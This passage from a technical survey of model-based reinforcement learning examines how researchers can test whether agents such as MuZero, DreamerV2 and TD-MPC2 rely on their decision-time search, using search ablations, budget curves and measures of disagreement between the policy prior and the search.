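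Wan and colleagues therefore replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail test. They measured the agent's return from starting points across the environment while it was still training only near T1. To pass, the agent had to come close to the best possible return both before the change and during this phase. They tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, on a task in which a two-part arm must reach one of two targets and the agent receives only images as input. Both agents did well before the change and failed after it, although DreamerV2 trained for 500,000 steps near T1.

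### Why an agent that plans can fail

DreamerV2 may have failed because its world model was wrong, rather than because it did not use the model to choose actions. Wan and colleagues mapped the rewards that the model predicted and found that it overestimated the reward at T1 after the change. Dreamer trains its model on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience, which still contained many visits to T1 from when it was worth 4. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with random episodes, the model learned the new reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

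Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by changing only the buffer. When new experience arrives from a part of the environment that the buffer already covers well, their version removes the oldest experience from that part and keeps the rest. With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2's model had predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1. If it still predicted 2 for T2, an agent that followed its rollouts faithfully would have gone to T1 and failed.

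MuZero can fail for a different reason. Wan and colleagues believe that part of its trouble comes from training its value function on targets that include value estimates stored from earlier searches. While the agent is confined near T1, it runs no new searches elsewhere, so the stored values for other states still reflect the old reward. In Mountain Car, the goals were about 80 to 120 steps away. A search with 50 simulations adds at most 50 imagined states, so it would have stopped before either goal and used the outdated value function. MuZero could therefore have gone to T1 even if its rollouts fully determined its choice.

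Whether an agent passes could also depend on when researchers test it. In another experiment, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested a simpler agent on a small grid with large ordinary buffers. It came close to the best return soon after the change, but then got worse as new experience from around T1 pushed the rest out of the buffer.

Before concluding that an agent ignores its rollouts, researchers should check whether its model predicts the new reward at T1 and the old rewards elsewhere. If the model does, and the agent's choices still don't change, it is more plausible that the agent ignores its rollouts, although its planning horizon may also be too short.

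### Why passing does not single out decision-time rollouts

van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. DreamerV2 is a clear example, because it runs no rollouts when it acts. It passed the test with the new buffer because its actor had trained on imagined episodes in which T1 was worth less. PlaNet passed too, but it uses its model to search for a sequence of actions each time it acts. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained passes from both agents by another method, which gives the model separate reward predictors for different parts of the environment. Both adapted faster than with the modified buffer, and the results were similar when the researchers added noise to the rewards and made the zone around T1 slippery. Even so, the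 test gives the same verdict on an agent that plans at decision time and one that plans only in the background.

In their simplest experiment, Wan and colleagues compared two agents on a grid that choose actions in the same way. Each uses its model to look one step ahead and adds the stored value of the next state. They differ only in which stored value they update at each time step. One agent updates the value of its current state, and the other updates the value of a randomly selected state. Both did equally well before the change, but only the agent with random updates passed. Near T1, the other agent never updated the values outside the zone. Since both agents planned identically at decision time, the background updates made the difference.

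After the change, the failing planner earned less than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the failing planner mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A higher return therefore did not show that an agent was planning.

To isolate decision-time rollouts, researchers could freeze the policy and value function and let only the world model learn from the change. If the agent then chose differently far from T1, background planning could not be the reason. But this test goes beyond observing behaviour and is close to editing the model directly. A negative result would also be ambiguous for agents such as MuZero, because their short rollouts may end at states whose frozen value estimates still reflect the old reward.

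## Removing search or changing its budget

Researchers can switch off an agent's search and let the agent keep acting. They usually train one agent, freeze its weights, and run it in the same environment under several search settings. In one setting, called a *policy-only ablation*, search is off and the policy prior chooses every action. In the others, the search runs a few simulations, the number it had in training, or many more. The encoder, world model, prior and value function stay the same throughout, so a difference in return or in the chosen actions must come from the search done while the agent is acting.

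Freezing the trained networks matters because training with less search produces a different agent. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) varied the number of simulations per step while holding total training time fixed. An intermediate number worked best, because more search per step leaves time for fewer episodes. This result shows how to divide training time, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent needs its search. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) therefore used the same networks for every method when comparing search methods in chess and 9×9 Go.

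The reverse design varies search during training and holds it constant during testing. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several MuZero networks on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with different search budgets, then tested them all with 50 simulations per move. Networks with larger training budgets improved faster, but a network trained with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, still learned an effective policy.

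### MuZero on eight tasks

Most later work on this question starts from a study by Hamrick and colleagues that combined both designs. It used eight tasks: two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated bodies. One body, Acrobot, is a double pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance, with few rewards along the way. MuZero ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks. The researchers trained each variant ten times per task, using different random seeds.

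The variants differ in where they use deep search. On the scale below, 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

| Variant | Training targets | Acting in training | Acting at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | Prior | Prior | 46.7% |
| Data | One step ahead | Search | Prior | 66.7% |
| Learn | Deep search | Prior | Prior | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Deep search | Search | Prior | 90.3% |
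| Full MuZero | Deep search | Search | Search | 100% |

Deeper search adds about 22 points when used for the training targets (One-Step to Learn) and 20 points when used to collect better experience (One-Step to Data). Neither comparison fully isolates search depth, because One-Step also trains its world model to predict only one step ahead, while the other variants train theirs to predict five.

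Learn+Data and full MuZero train in the same way and differ only at test time, so only this comparison tests decision-time rollouts. Removing them lowers performance by 9.7 points. By test time, the prior had already captured most of the benefit of search, which supports the claim that rollouts during training shaped the policy. Priors trained with search limited to two steps ahead still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, so the training rollouts did not need to be long.

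The median is 9.7 points, but results differ greatly between tasks. The next table gives each task's median result, with the worst and best of the ten seeds in brackets.

| Task | Without search at test time | With search | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 203 (139–291) | 620 (591–633) | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go, share of games won | 0.40 (0.34–0.44) | 0.72 (0.70–0.77) | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 692 (426–800) | 788 (712–863) | 87.7% |
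| Sokoban, share of puzzles solved | 0.85 (0.77–0.88) | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 (33,780–49,256) | 45,347 (41,840–50,584) | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 840 (592–897) | 886 (868–905) | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 300 (298–302) | 310 (304–319) | 96.8% |
| Hero | 29,970 (14,059–37,245) | 29,917 (16,105–37,181) | 100.3% |

Without search, the agent loses two thirds of its score in Acrobot and nearly half in Go. The mean loss over the eight tasks is 19 points, twice the median. The results are more reliable in Acrobot, Go, Sokoban and Minipacman, where the worst run with search beat the best run without it. Humanoid has a larger median loss than Minipacman, but its scores with and without search overlap across seeds, so a researcher who ran only one or two seeds could have found no loss or a much bigger one.

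One confound remains in this comparison. Without search, these agents sample their actions from the prior, but with search they sample from the visit counts, at a temperature that falls over training and so makes the choice less random. Some of the gain from search could therefore come from making fewer random moves, which may matter a good deal when balancing a pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues avoided this confound in Ms. Pacman by having the raw network always play its top action, and search still did better at every stage of training.

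### Larger budgets, a perfect model and a search without the prior

Hamrick and colleagues also took the trained networks for the seven tasks other than Go and changed only the search. Across these 70 networks, scores were 7.4 percentage points higher with the normal search budget than with no search. Larger budgets added little. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly with more simulations, Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no clear trend. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, possibly because errors in the world model accumulate along longer rollouts.

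A fall in return is still evidence that rollouts affect actions. If the Minipacman agent had ignored the extra simulations, its score would have stayed the same. Researchers who ask only whether search helps can overlook its effect on actions, because search may improve some choices and spoil others, leaving the average return almost unchanged.

To see how much the model's errors mattered, the researchers let MuZero search with the real environment instead of its learned model. Scores now rose with the search budget in every task except Hero, but the typical gain over the baseline was only about two points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain is unfair, because the simulator includes information the agent can't observe, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

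Replacing the search method had a much larger effect. *Breadth-first search* tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the prior, and picks the action with the highest value found. Any amount of it made performance collapse, whether the search used the learned model or the real environment. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations cover each action one step ahead. An agent that picked the action with the highest of these five values did far worse than the prior alone.

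Hamrick and colleagues think errors in the value function cause this failure. The function was trained on states that the policy tends to reach, so its errors are probably larger for actions the policy rarely takes. A search that tries all actions equally and takes the maximum will often select an action whose value is overestimated. The prior normally prevents this in MuZero by keeping the search near familiar states. Switching MuZero's search on or off therefore tests rollouts that the prior has steered, and provides little evidence about how the agent would act on rollouts alone.

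Search might help more in unfamiliar environments. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. When agents searched with the learned model, performance improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real environment instead produced larger gains, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

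### TD-MPC2 on 103 tasks

MuZero's prior is trained to match the results of its search, so it should perform fairly well without search. TD-MPC2 is a useful comparison because its prior is trained using the value function instead. Goh and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 103 tasks from four collections: DMControl (simulated bodies), Meta-World and ManiSkill2 (robot manipulation), and MyoSuite (simulated muscles and bones). They used three seeds per task and froze the trained agents before changing how they chose actions.

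The table gives return for DMControl and the percentage of successful episodes for the rest, with 95% confidence intervals. In the last two rows, the agent plans at regular intervals and otherwise follows the separate network that Goh and colleagues trained to imitate the planner.

| How the agent acts | DMControl | Meta-World | MyoSuite | ManiSkill2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner, 512 candidates | 820 ± 55 | 84 ± 9 | 40 ± 20 | 65 ± 54 |
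| Planner with 64 candidates | 639 ± 100 | 85 ± 7 | 24 ± 16 | 63 ± 53 |
| Policy prior only | 560 ± 105 | 82 ± 8 | 18 ± 15 | 48 ± 56 |
| Imitation network only | 623 ± 91 | 87 ± 8 | 35 ± 16 | 19 ± 39 |
| Planning on 50% of steps | 813 ± 57 | 86 ± 7 | 45 ± 21 | 60 ± 44 |
| Planning on 10% of steps | 699 ± 83 | 86 ± 8 | 40 ± 21 | 28 ± 46 |

Without planning, TD-MPC2 loses about a third of its return on DMControl and more than half of its successes on MyoSuite, but almost nothing on Meta-World. The ManiSkill2 results are too uncertain to rank the methods because an interval of 65 ± 54 extends to 119%, and a success rate can't exceed 100%.

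These intervals describe the spread across tasks, so they are wide partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Since every method ran on the same tasks, subtracting one method's result from another's on each task would remove this variation. The overlapping intervals on MyoSuite therefore don't show that planning made no difference there.

With 64 candidates instead of 512, the planner recovers only about 30% of the DMControl gap between the prior and the full planner. Fewer imagined futures may not be the only reason, because TD-MPC2 normally refits its bell curve to the best 64 candidates. If that number stayed the same, the smaller search would keep all its candidates and could only give the bad ones less weight. The smaller search also saved little time (26.9 milliseconds per decision instead of 27.3) because most of that time goes to fixed overheads on the graphics processor,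 so the number of candidates can be a poor measure of computing time.

On DMControl, planning on every second step recovers about 96% of the difference in return between the imitation network and the full planner, and planning on one step in ten recovers 39%. An occasional planned action may be enough to correct the imitation network's mistakes before they grow. Leaving out any one planning step therefore usually lowers the return only slightly, even though leaving them all out lowers it substantially.

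It also matters which steps the agent plans on. Goh and colleagues added a detector that starts the planner only when the current latent state is sufficiently unusual compared with those the imitation network had visited. At one setting, the agent planned on 18% of DMControl steps and had a return of 785, compared with 743 when it planned on a fixed 20%. This fits the idea that rollouts change the outcome mostly in unfamiliar states, although the intervals overlap. On MyoSuite, however, planning on a fixed 10% of steps was enough to match the full planner.

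The researchers then disturbed the agents in 102 of the tasks, combining noise in their observations and actions with sudden pushes, sustained forces and altered gravity. On DMControl, the full planner's return fell by 25% to 616, the prior's by 30% to 390 and the imitation network's by 35% to 405. Planning made the agent somewhat more robust in relative terms, but the gap between planner and prior shrank from 260 points to 226. On Meta-World, all three ended up between 47% and 51%. The disturbances made the tasks harder without making planning at decision time matter much more.

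### Budget curves in games

The effects of search budget are clearest in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a frozen MuZero network at Go with up to 10 seconds of thinking time per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. Its play kept improving over the whole range and matched that of AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. The gap between short and long searches also persisted throughout training, consistent with earlier results for AlphaGo Zero.

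Across 57 Atari games, by contrast, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined a little. The network had been trained with 50 simulations, but it also played well with one, which amounts to following the prior policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search", and that search helped less in Atari because the model was less accurate. Hamrick and colleagues' test with a perfect model suggests that model inaccuracy is not the full explanation, at least in the tasks they studied.

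*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is unusual in recording both results and moves. Its frozen network scored 0.318 against a fixed opponent when it used 200 simulations per move, 0.580 with 600 and 0.748 with 1,600. Over most of the range, each doubling of simulations added about 81 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, which is enough to score about 61% against the weaker version. In 27.6% of positions, the search's top move after 600 simulations differed from its top move after 10,000, so the additional simulations changed the choice in at least those positions.

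Few studies report the second kind of number, and return is a poor substitute because different actions can earn the same return. Success rates are especially coarse because they count a clumsy success the same as an efficient one. The 84% and 82% success rates on Meta-World could occur if the planner rarely changes the prior's action, or if it changes nearly every action but many different arm movements can complete the tasks.

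### Where a budget effect can come from

When more search changes the action, the cause may be something other than the predicted events. At the junction described earlier, the imagined values were the same at 50 simulations as at 900, and the extra simulations only reduced the weight of the prior. Hamrick and colleagues make the same point about depth-limited searches, where the result stays close to the prior with few simulations and approaches the highest-value action with more.

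Extra simulations can also help by averaging out errors in the value function. Suppose that turning right is truly better than turning left by 0.1, and that every value estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the robot averages n estimates for each action, the chance that right comes out ahead is:

Φ(0.1 · √n / (0.3 · √2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 59% with one estimate per action and 88% with 25. Because MuZero's model is deterministic, MuZero has to visit different imagined states to get different estimates, and a deeper tree provides those states. A larger budget would improve the robot's choices even if the states were useful only as 25 slightly different inputs to the value function.

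*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compares a raw network with the same network combined with each of four search methods. Every method beat the raw network by a significant margin. The simplest, a flat Monte Carlo search, mostly averages more samples as its budget grows, while the adaptive methods use early simulations to direct later ones. When the budget rose from 200 to 1,600 simulations per move, the adaptive methods improved much more than the flat search. Averaging may well explain part of the improvement over the raw network, but it can't easily explain why the adaptive methods gained more from the larger budget.

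Whether planning helps can also depend on the value function used to score the end of each rollout. *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026) combined a planner like TD-MPC2's with a diffusion policy, which produces sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The planner normally scores the end of a rollout by the value of the state reached. When it used the value of the policy's next action in that state instead, return on a simulated one-legged hopper fell from 3,115 to 1,483, compared with 3,074 for the policy without a planner. The variant may also have trained with the altered estimate, which would have affected more than its final decisions.

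### When the prior has learned from the planner

Amortisation trains the policy to choose the actions the planner would choose, which complicates every policy-only ablation. It makes the overdetermination described earlier likely, so removing the planner may barely reduce performance even if its rollouts produced every action while it was running.

A small loss therefore shows that a network can replace the rollouts in the states tested, but not that the rollouts had no effect. For example, Goh and colleagues' imitation network succeeded 35% of the time on MyoSuite, compared with 40% for the planner and 18% for the prior, but it had learned from actions that the planner chose with the help of rollouts.

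The same reasoning limits comparisons between agents. When acting from their priors, MuZero kept 94.8% of its score on Cheetah and 87.7% on Humanoid, while TD-MPC2 kept 68% of its return over all the DMControl tasks. Much of this difference may come from how the two priors learn, and the sets of tasks also differ, so the figures don't show that TD-MPC2 relies more on its rollouts. Replacing TD-MPC2's prior with the imitation network raises the share kept on DMControl to 76%, even though the planner is unchanged.

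An amortised policy does not always learn to match its planner. El Asri and colleagues fine-tuned their diffusion policy on trajectories from the planner, then compared the full system with the policy alone. The two performed nearly equally on the hopper and a simulated walker. On two sets of kitchen tasks, removing the planner lowered the success rate from 94% to 77% and from 98% to 74%. The published score on HalfCheetah, a running task, drops far more, from 13,775 to 1,179, but the second figure may be a misprint, since the policy had scored 5,108 before any fine-tuning.

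El Asri and colleagues suspect that diffusion policies do badly on HalfCheetah when they carry out several actions before observing again. Their planner replans at every step. If the policy-only version also carried out several actions per observation, removing the planner reduced the agent's feedback as well as its foresight. A fair ablation should keep the number of observations per action the same.

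### Better controls

A *depth-one search* is the most useful addition to these designs. It keeps the prior, the selection rule and the number of simulations, but stops every simulation at the first imagined state. Any advantage the normal search has over this version must come from looking further ahead, and if the depth-one search outperforms the prior, the gain must come from evaluating the immediate results of actions.

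*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used a related control for two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. It tested each program with its policy network alone, with 400 simulations, and with a value-only rule that evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. The value-only rule drops the prior, so if it plays worse than the policy network, the cause may be overvalued, unfamiliar moves, which also ruined breadth-first search in Sokoban. A control that keeps the prior avoids this ambiguity.

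TD-MPC2 allows an even stricter version of this test. Its value function can score an action in the current state directly, so the planner could sample and refit candidate actions as usual but score them without running the world model. If this matched the full planner, most of the benefit of planning would come from optimising over actions rather than from the rollouts. Goh and colleagues' policy-only condition removes both the optimisation and the rollouts, so it cannot separate their effects.

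A compute-matched control tests whether the content of the rollouts matters. The agent runs the same number of simulations with the same networks, but the researcher shuffles the imagined values among the actions or substitutes rollouts from another moment in the episode. If the agent performs equally well with shuffled rollouts, it does not need their content, but if it performs worse than its prior alone, it is following the content even when it is wrong. At the junction, swapping the values of left and right would send the robot left instead of right with 900 simulations, while with 50 it would go left either way.

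Shuffling supplies misleading information, so it can make search look more valuable than it is. Researchers should pair it with a neutral version that gives every action the same imagined value. In MuZero, this makes visit counts proportional to the prior. The same change would not recover the prior in TD-MPC2, because most candidates are random draws around the previous plan, and without useful scores the planner would stay near them. The neutral baseline for TD-MPC2 therefore has to run the planner, discard its output and execute the prior's action. On a real robot, this would also keep the delay the same, which matters because planning takes about 27 milliseconds per step and the prior takes about 2.

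Search settings can also affect the result of a budget test. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* used one set of parameters for all its searches and cautions against ranking them at any single budget, since each may need tuning for its number of simulations. Similarly, a decline at 625 simulations could mean that an exploration factor chosen for 50 no longer suits the search. Tuning the settings for each budget on separate episodes would reduce that risk, and training with several seeds would show whether the result holds for the method or only for one network.

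## Comparing the policy prior with the action search selects

Changes in individual actions may not show up in average return, so a more direct test compares actions state by state. In a fixed state, a researcher records the policy prior's top action, then runs the search and compares that action with the one the search selects. The test needs no extra episodes, because MuZero and TD-MPC2 both compute the prior whenever they plan.

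### Measures of disagreement

The *disagreement rate* is the share of n recorded states in which the two actions differ:

disagreement rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[prior's top action in sᵢ ≠ search-selected action in sᵢ]

The bracket counts 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares whole distributions instead of top actions. If p(a) is the share of visits that action a received, then:

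KL(search ‖ prior) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / prior(a))

KL(search ‖ prior) is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the search gives more visits to actions with low prior probability. The order matters because KL(prior ‖ search) becomes infinite if the search never visits an action with nonzero prior probability, which happens often with small search budgets.

The *value gap* measures how much better the search's choice looks:

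value gap = Q(search-selected action) − Q(prior's top action)

The junction with a prior of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right gives these results when the robot takes the most visited action:

| Measure | 50 simulations | 900 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to left and right | 34 and 16 | 268 and 632 |
| Top actions differ | no | yes |
| KL(search ‖ prior) | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Value gap | 0 | 0.10 |

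At 50 simulations, the search has raised the share of the action "right" from 20% to 32%. This change shows up in the KL divergence but not in the disagreement rate.

With continuous actions, the planner and the prior almost never choose exactly the same action, so the disagreement rate would be close to 100% and uninformative. Researchers can instead measure the distance between the two actions. If the prior proposes 0.1 for steering and 0.9 for speed, and the planner chooses 0.4 and 0.5, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. How large a difference this is depends on how much each policy's actions vary. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². The steering difference of 0.3 gives a divergence of 4.5 if σ is 0.1, but 0.18 if σ is 0.5.

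### How strongly the prior pulls on the search

The prior's pull on the visit counts follows a fairly simple formula. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the search used by AlphaZero and MuZero approximately solves a problem from a different branch of reinforcement learning. *Regularised policy optimisation* looks for a better policy but penalises it for moving away from the old one. In this case, the visit shares approach the distribution y that maximises:

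Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(prior ‖ y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N)

Here N is the number of simulations, A is the number of actions and c is the exploration factor. The first term favours actions with high values, and the second favours staying near the prior. Because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, a larger budget makes the search follow the values more and the prior less. The exact solution is:

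y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the junction, λ is 0.170 with 50 simulations, and the formula gives right a share of 0.330. The counts give 0.327, once each action gets the one extra visit that Grill and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. With 900 simulations, λ is 0.042 and the shares are 0.703 and 0.702.

Grill and colleagues proved that if the solution stays constant during the search, the visit counts differ from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + N), or about 0.02 for two actions and 50 simulations. In a real search the solution changes, because the values change as the tree grows. If a late simulation finds a very good outcome, the search may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it. The search and the prior can therefore agree because the search ran out of simulations just after finding something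 better.

The researchers tested a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts to act, search and train its prior. On Ms. Pacman, this version scored much higher than the original with 5 simulations per move, and about the same from roughly 24 simulations. Anyone who records the search's values can also compute the exact solution. If the exact solution favours one action and the counts another, the counts are probably lagging behind.

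### Guaranteed improvement at small budgets

When search departs from the prior, it may also select a worse action. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from the prior gets an average reward of 0.2. An agent that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions, then takes the better one, always gets a reward of 0 because it never tries the third.

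Their solution adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's prior probability. Picking the action with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the prior. The search tries the n actions with the highest totals, adds to each total a term that increases with the action's value, and selects the action with the highest new total. This term can only move the choice to an action that is worth at least as much. The selected action is therefore at least as good on average as a sample from the prior, even with two simulations. In the example, if the value term is large enough to outweigh the rest of the total, the average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49, which is the chance that the third action is among the two tried.

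The guarantee requires correct action values. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) restates this condition as reliable value estimates and correct backups, which pass values up the tree. The proof does not require the action values to come from long rollouts.

This method also makes matched comparisons easy. The same random numbers determine both the sample from the prior and the search's selection, so a researcher can compute which action the agent would have taken without the value term. If that action differs from the one the search selected, the difference must come from the values.

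The selection rule affects how often the search and the prior disagree. Suppose the junction robot used this method with its published settings and gave each action 25 of its 50 simulations. Right's value is higher by 0.1, which would add 7.5 to its total relative to left's, and left's higher prior would offset only about 1.4 of that. The robot would turn right more than 99% of the time, whereas MuZero's usual rule gives left most of the visits with the same prior, values and budget. Two agents' disagreement rates may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to their world models.

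### Measured gaps in continuous control

TD-MPC2's prior learns from the value function rather than from the planner, so the two can diverge. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked the performance of both during training on three running tasks. The prior performed about as well as the planner on Walker Run, but it improved little on the harder Humanoid Run and Dog Run, where the planner still performed well.

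They also measured a value gap over whole action sequences by subtracting the average predicted value of the prior's proposals from the predicted value of the planner's final sequence. This gap kept growing during training on Humanoid Run and Dog Run, while on Walker Run the planner had little left to improve. Some gap is expected even with a very good prior, because the planner selects from many random candidates while the prior's proposals are averaged. Comparing the planner's sequence with the best of the prior's proposals would be stricter.

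The same researchers built BMPC, a version of the agent whose prior learns to imitate the planner by minimising the KL divergence between their bell curves. Its prior performed "nearly on par" with its planner across 28 DMControl tasks. On the seven hardest, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a return of 795, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Most of the benefit seems to have come through the value function. On Dog Run and Humanoid Run, using the imitating prior to train the value function improved performance, but adding that prior's proposals to TD-MPC2's planner did not.

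A poor value function can also create disagreement. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that TD-MPC2's planner collects the training data, while its value function estimates the return from following the prior. The prior may favour actions that the planner rarely takes, so the data seldom corrects overestimates of their value. The researchers compared the value function's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the prior chose every action.

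| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the running task, the value function's estimate was almost 23 times the true value. The planner uses this function to score the ends of its rollouts, so a large value gap could reflect the function's errors rather than a better plan. Switching search off for a single decision, as described earlier, avoids this problem because it compares the actual returns after each choice.

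Lin and colleagues modified the prior's training to keep it closer to the planner's stored choices. This reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. *Beyond Policy Alignment* reports that the return rises from 196 to 852 on the running task but stays at about 100 on a difficult balancing task. The comparison favours the modified agent because it trained for three million steps, while the TD-MPC2 results come from runs of two million.

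Lin and colleagues also proved that a difference in return implies some disagreement between the policies:

largest total variation in any state ≥ (1 − γ)² / (2 · maximum reward) · |difference in return|

*Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A difference in return between two policies gives only a very weak lower bound on it. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted return is 100, and a difference of 50 guarantees a total variation of only 0.0025 in some state. A difference between the action distributions does not imply any difference in return, since different actions can earn the same return.

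That limits what *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) can show. Its simulated robot arm receives a picture of the goal and represents the scene as a few vectors, roughly one per object. The prior was trained on expert demonstrations. The planner starts from the prior's proposed actions and adjusts them step by step to bring the predicted scene closer to the goal. The table shows success rates over 50 episodes per task.

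| How the arm acts | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner starting from the prior | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Prior only | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planner without the prior | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Spieler and colleagues call the improvement on the last two tasks notable, but it amounts to three more successes on Stack and two on Square. The 95% interval for the planner on Stack runs from 29% to 56%. On the first two tasks, the researchers found that the planner often moved close to the goal but didn't push hard enough to finish, so its actions may still have differed from the prior's. If the actions were similar, it may be because the planner starts from the prior's actions and didn't move far from them. Measuring the distance between its starting and final actions would show whether this happened. Imitation can't explain the similarity, because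 the prior never learned from the planner.

Published disagreement rates between prior and search appear to be scarce for board games and Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues, for example, compared MuZero's raw network with searches of several lengths, but reported playing strength and scores. The 27.6% disagreement rate in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* is between two searches, with 600 and 10,000 simulations. When those searches choose different moves, the prior's top move can match at most one of them, so the prior's disagreement rate with at least one of the searches must be 13.8% or higher.

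### Ruling out chance

When the prior and the search choose different actions in the same state, the search was pivotal there, provided that the agent would otherwise have followed the prior and the difference is not due to chance. But without a search, TD-MPC2 could either follow its prior or continue the plan from the previous time step, so the search might be pivotal compared with one fallback but not the other.

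Chance matters most when agents sample their actions. At the junction with 50 simulations, a random draw from the prior and an independent draw from the visit counts differ 39% of the time. Sampling alone can produce this much disagreement, since two independent draws from the same visit counts differ 44% of the time. With matched randomness, the researcher draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both policies, turning left if it falls below that policy's probability of left. The prior and the search then differ only 12% of the time, which is exactly the amount of probability the search moved from left to right.

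The rate at which a search disagrees with a re-run of itself is its *noise floor*. MuZero's model is deterministic, so its noise floor is zero if the agent always takes the most visited action and adds no exploration noise. TD-MPC2 samples new candidates in every search and then draws its action from the final normal distribution. Lin and colleagues list settings that keep this distribution's standard deviation at 0.05 or more in each dimension. For the dog, whose actions have 36 dimensions, two draws from the same distribution would typically be at least about 0.4 apart, so sampling alone could explain a distance of 0.4 between planner and prior.

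If the disagreement rate is higher than the noise floor, the search must select the prior's top action less than half the time in some states. A lower rate is harder to interpret. If a search picks the prior's top action in 90% of runs, it disagrees with the prior in 10% of them, but two runs from the same state disagree with each other at least 18% of the time. It is therefore better to repeat the search many times in each state and compare its most common action with the prior's top action.

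### Separating one-step values from longer predictions

Even a reliable disagreement between the prior and the search does not show that the agent looked several steps ahead. At the junction, the search runs 900 simulations and selects a different action from the one the prior favors, but the values it uses never change. A search that stopped at the first imagined state could therefore select the same action.

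The depth-one search described in the previous section can separate these cases state by state. For each state, the researcher records the prior's top action, the depth-one search's choice and the full search's choice. Suppose the full search departs from the prior in 200 of 1,000 states, and the depth-one search makes the same change in 140 of them. Evaluating the immediate results of each action was enough to produce the change in those 140 states, so longer predictions were needed in at most 60. In another 30 states, say, the depth-one search might reject the prior's action and the full search return to it. The longer predictions changed the choice there too, but the disagreement rate counts those states as agreement.

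Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on the humanoid running task with planning horizons of one and three steps. The three-step version eventually performed better. Its value-function error grew more slowly later in training, while the one-step version's error kept growing almost linearly. Because the two versions ended up with different value functions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer rollouts at decision time. Isolating that effect would require running one trained agent with both horizons.

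### When the prior has learned from the search

In agents such as MuZero and BMPC, the policy prior is trained to imitate the search, so agreement between their actions is ambiguous. The search may have no influence on the action, or it may have influenced it earlier, through the prior's training. The results of Hamrick and colleagues make the second explanation plausible for MuZero.

Comparing *checkpoints*, copies of the agent saved at different points in training, can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the junction robot always searches with 50 simulations, and after each round of training its prior exactly matches the search result from the previous round. The table uses the exact solution from Grill and colleagues instead of whole-number visit counts, so its first row differs slightly from the counts above.

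| Round | Prior for right | Search for right | Top actions | KL(search ‖ prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | both left | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | both left | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.62 | prior left, search right | 0.04 |
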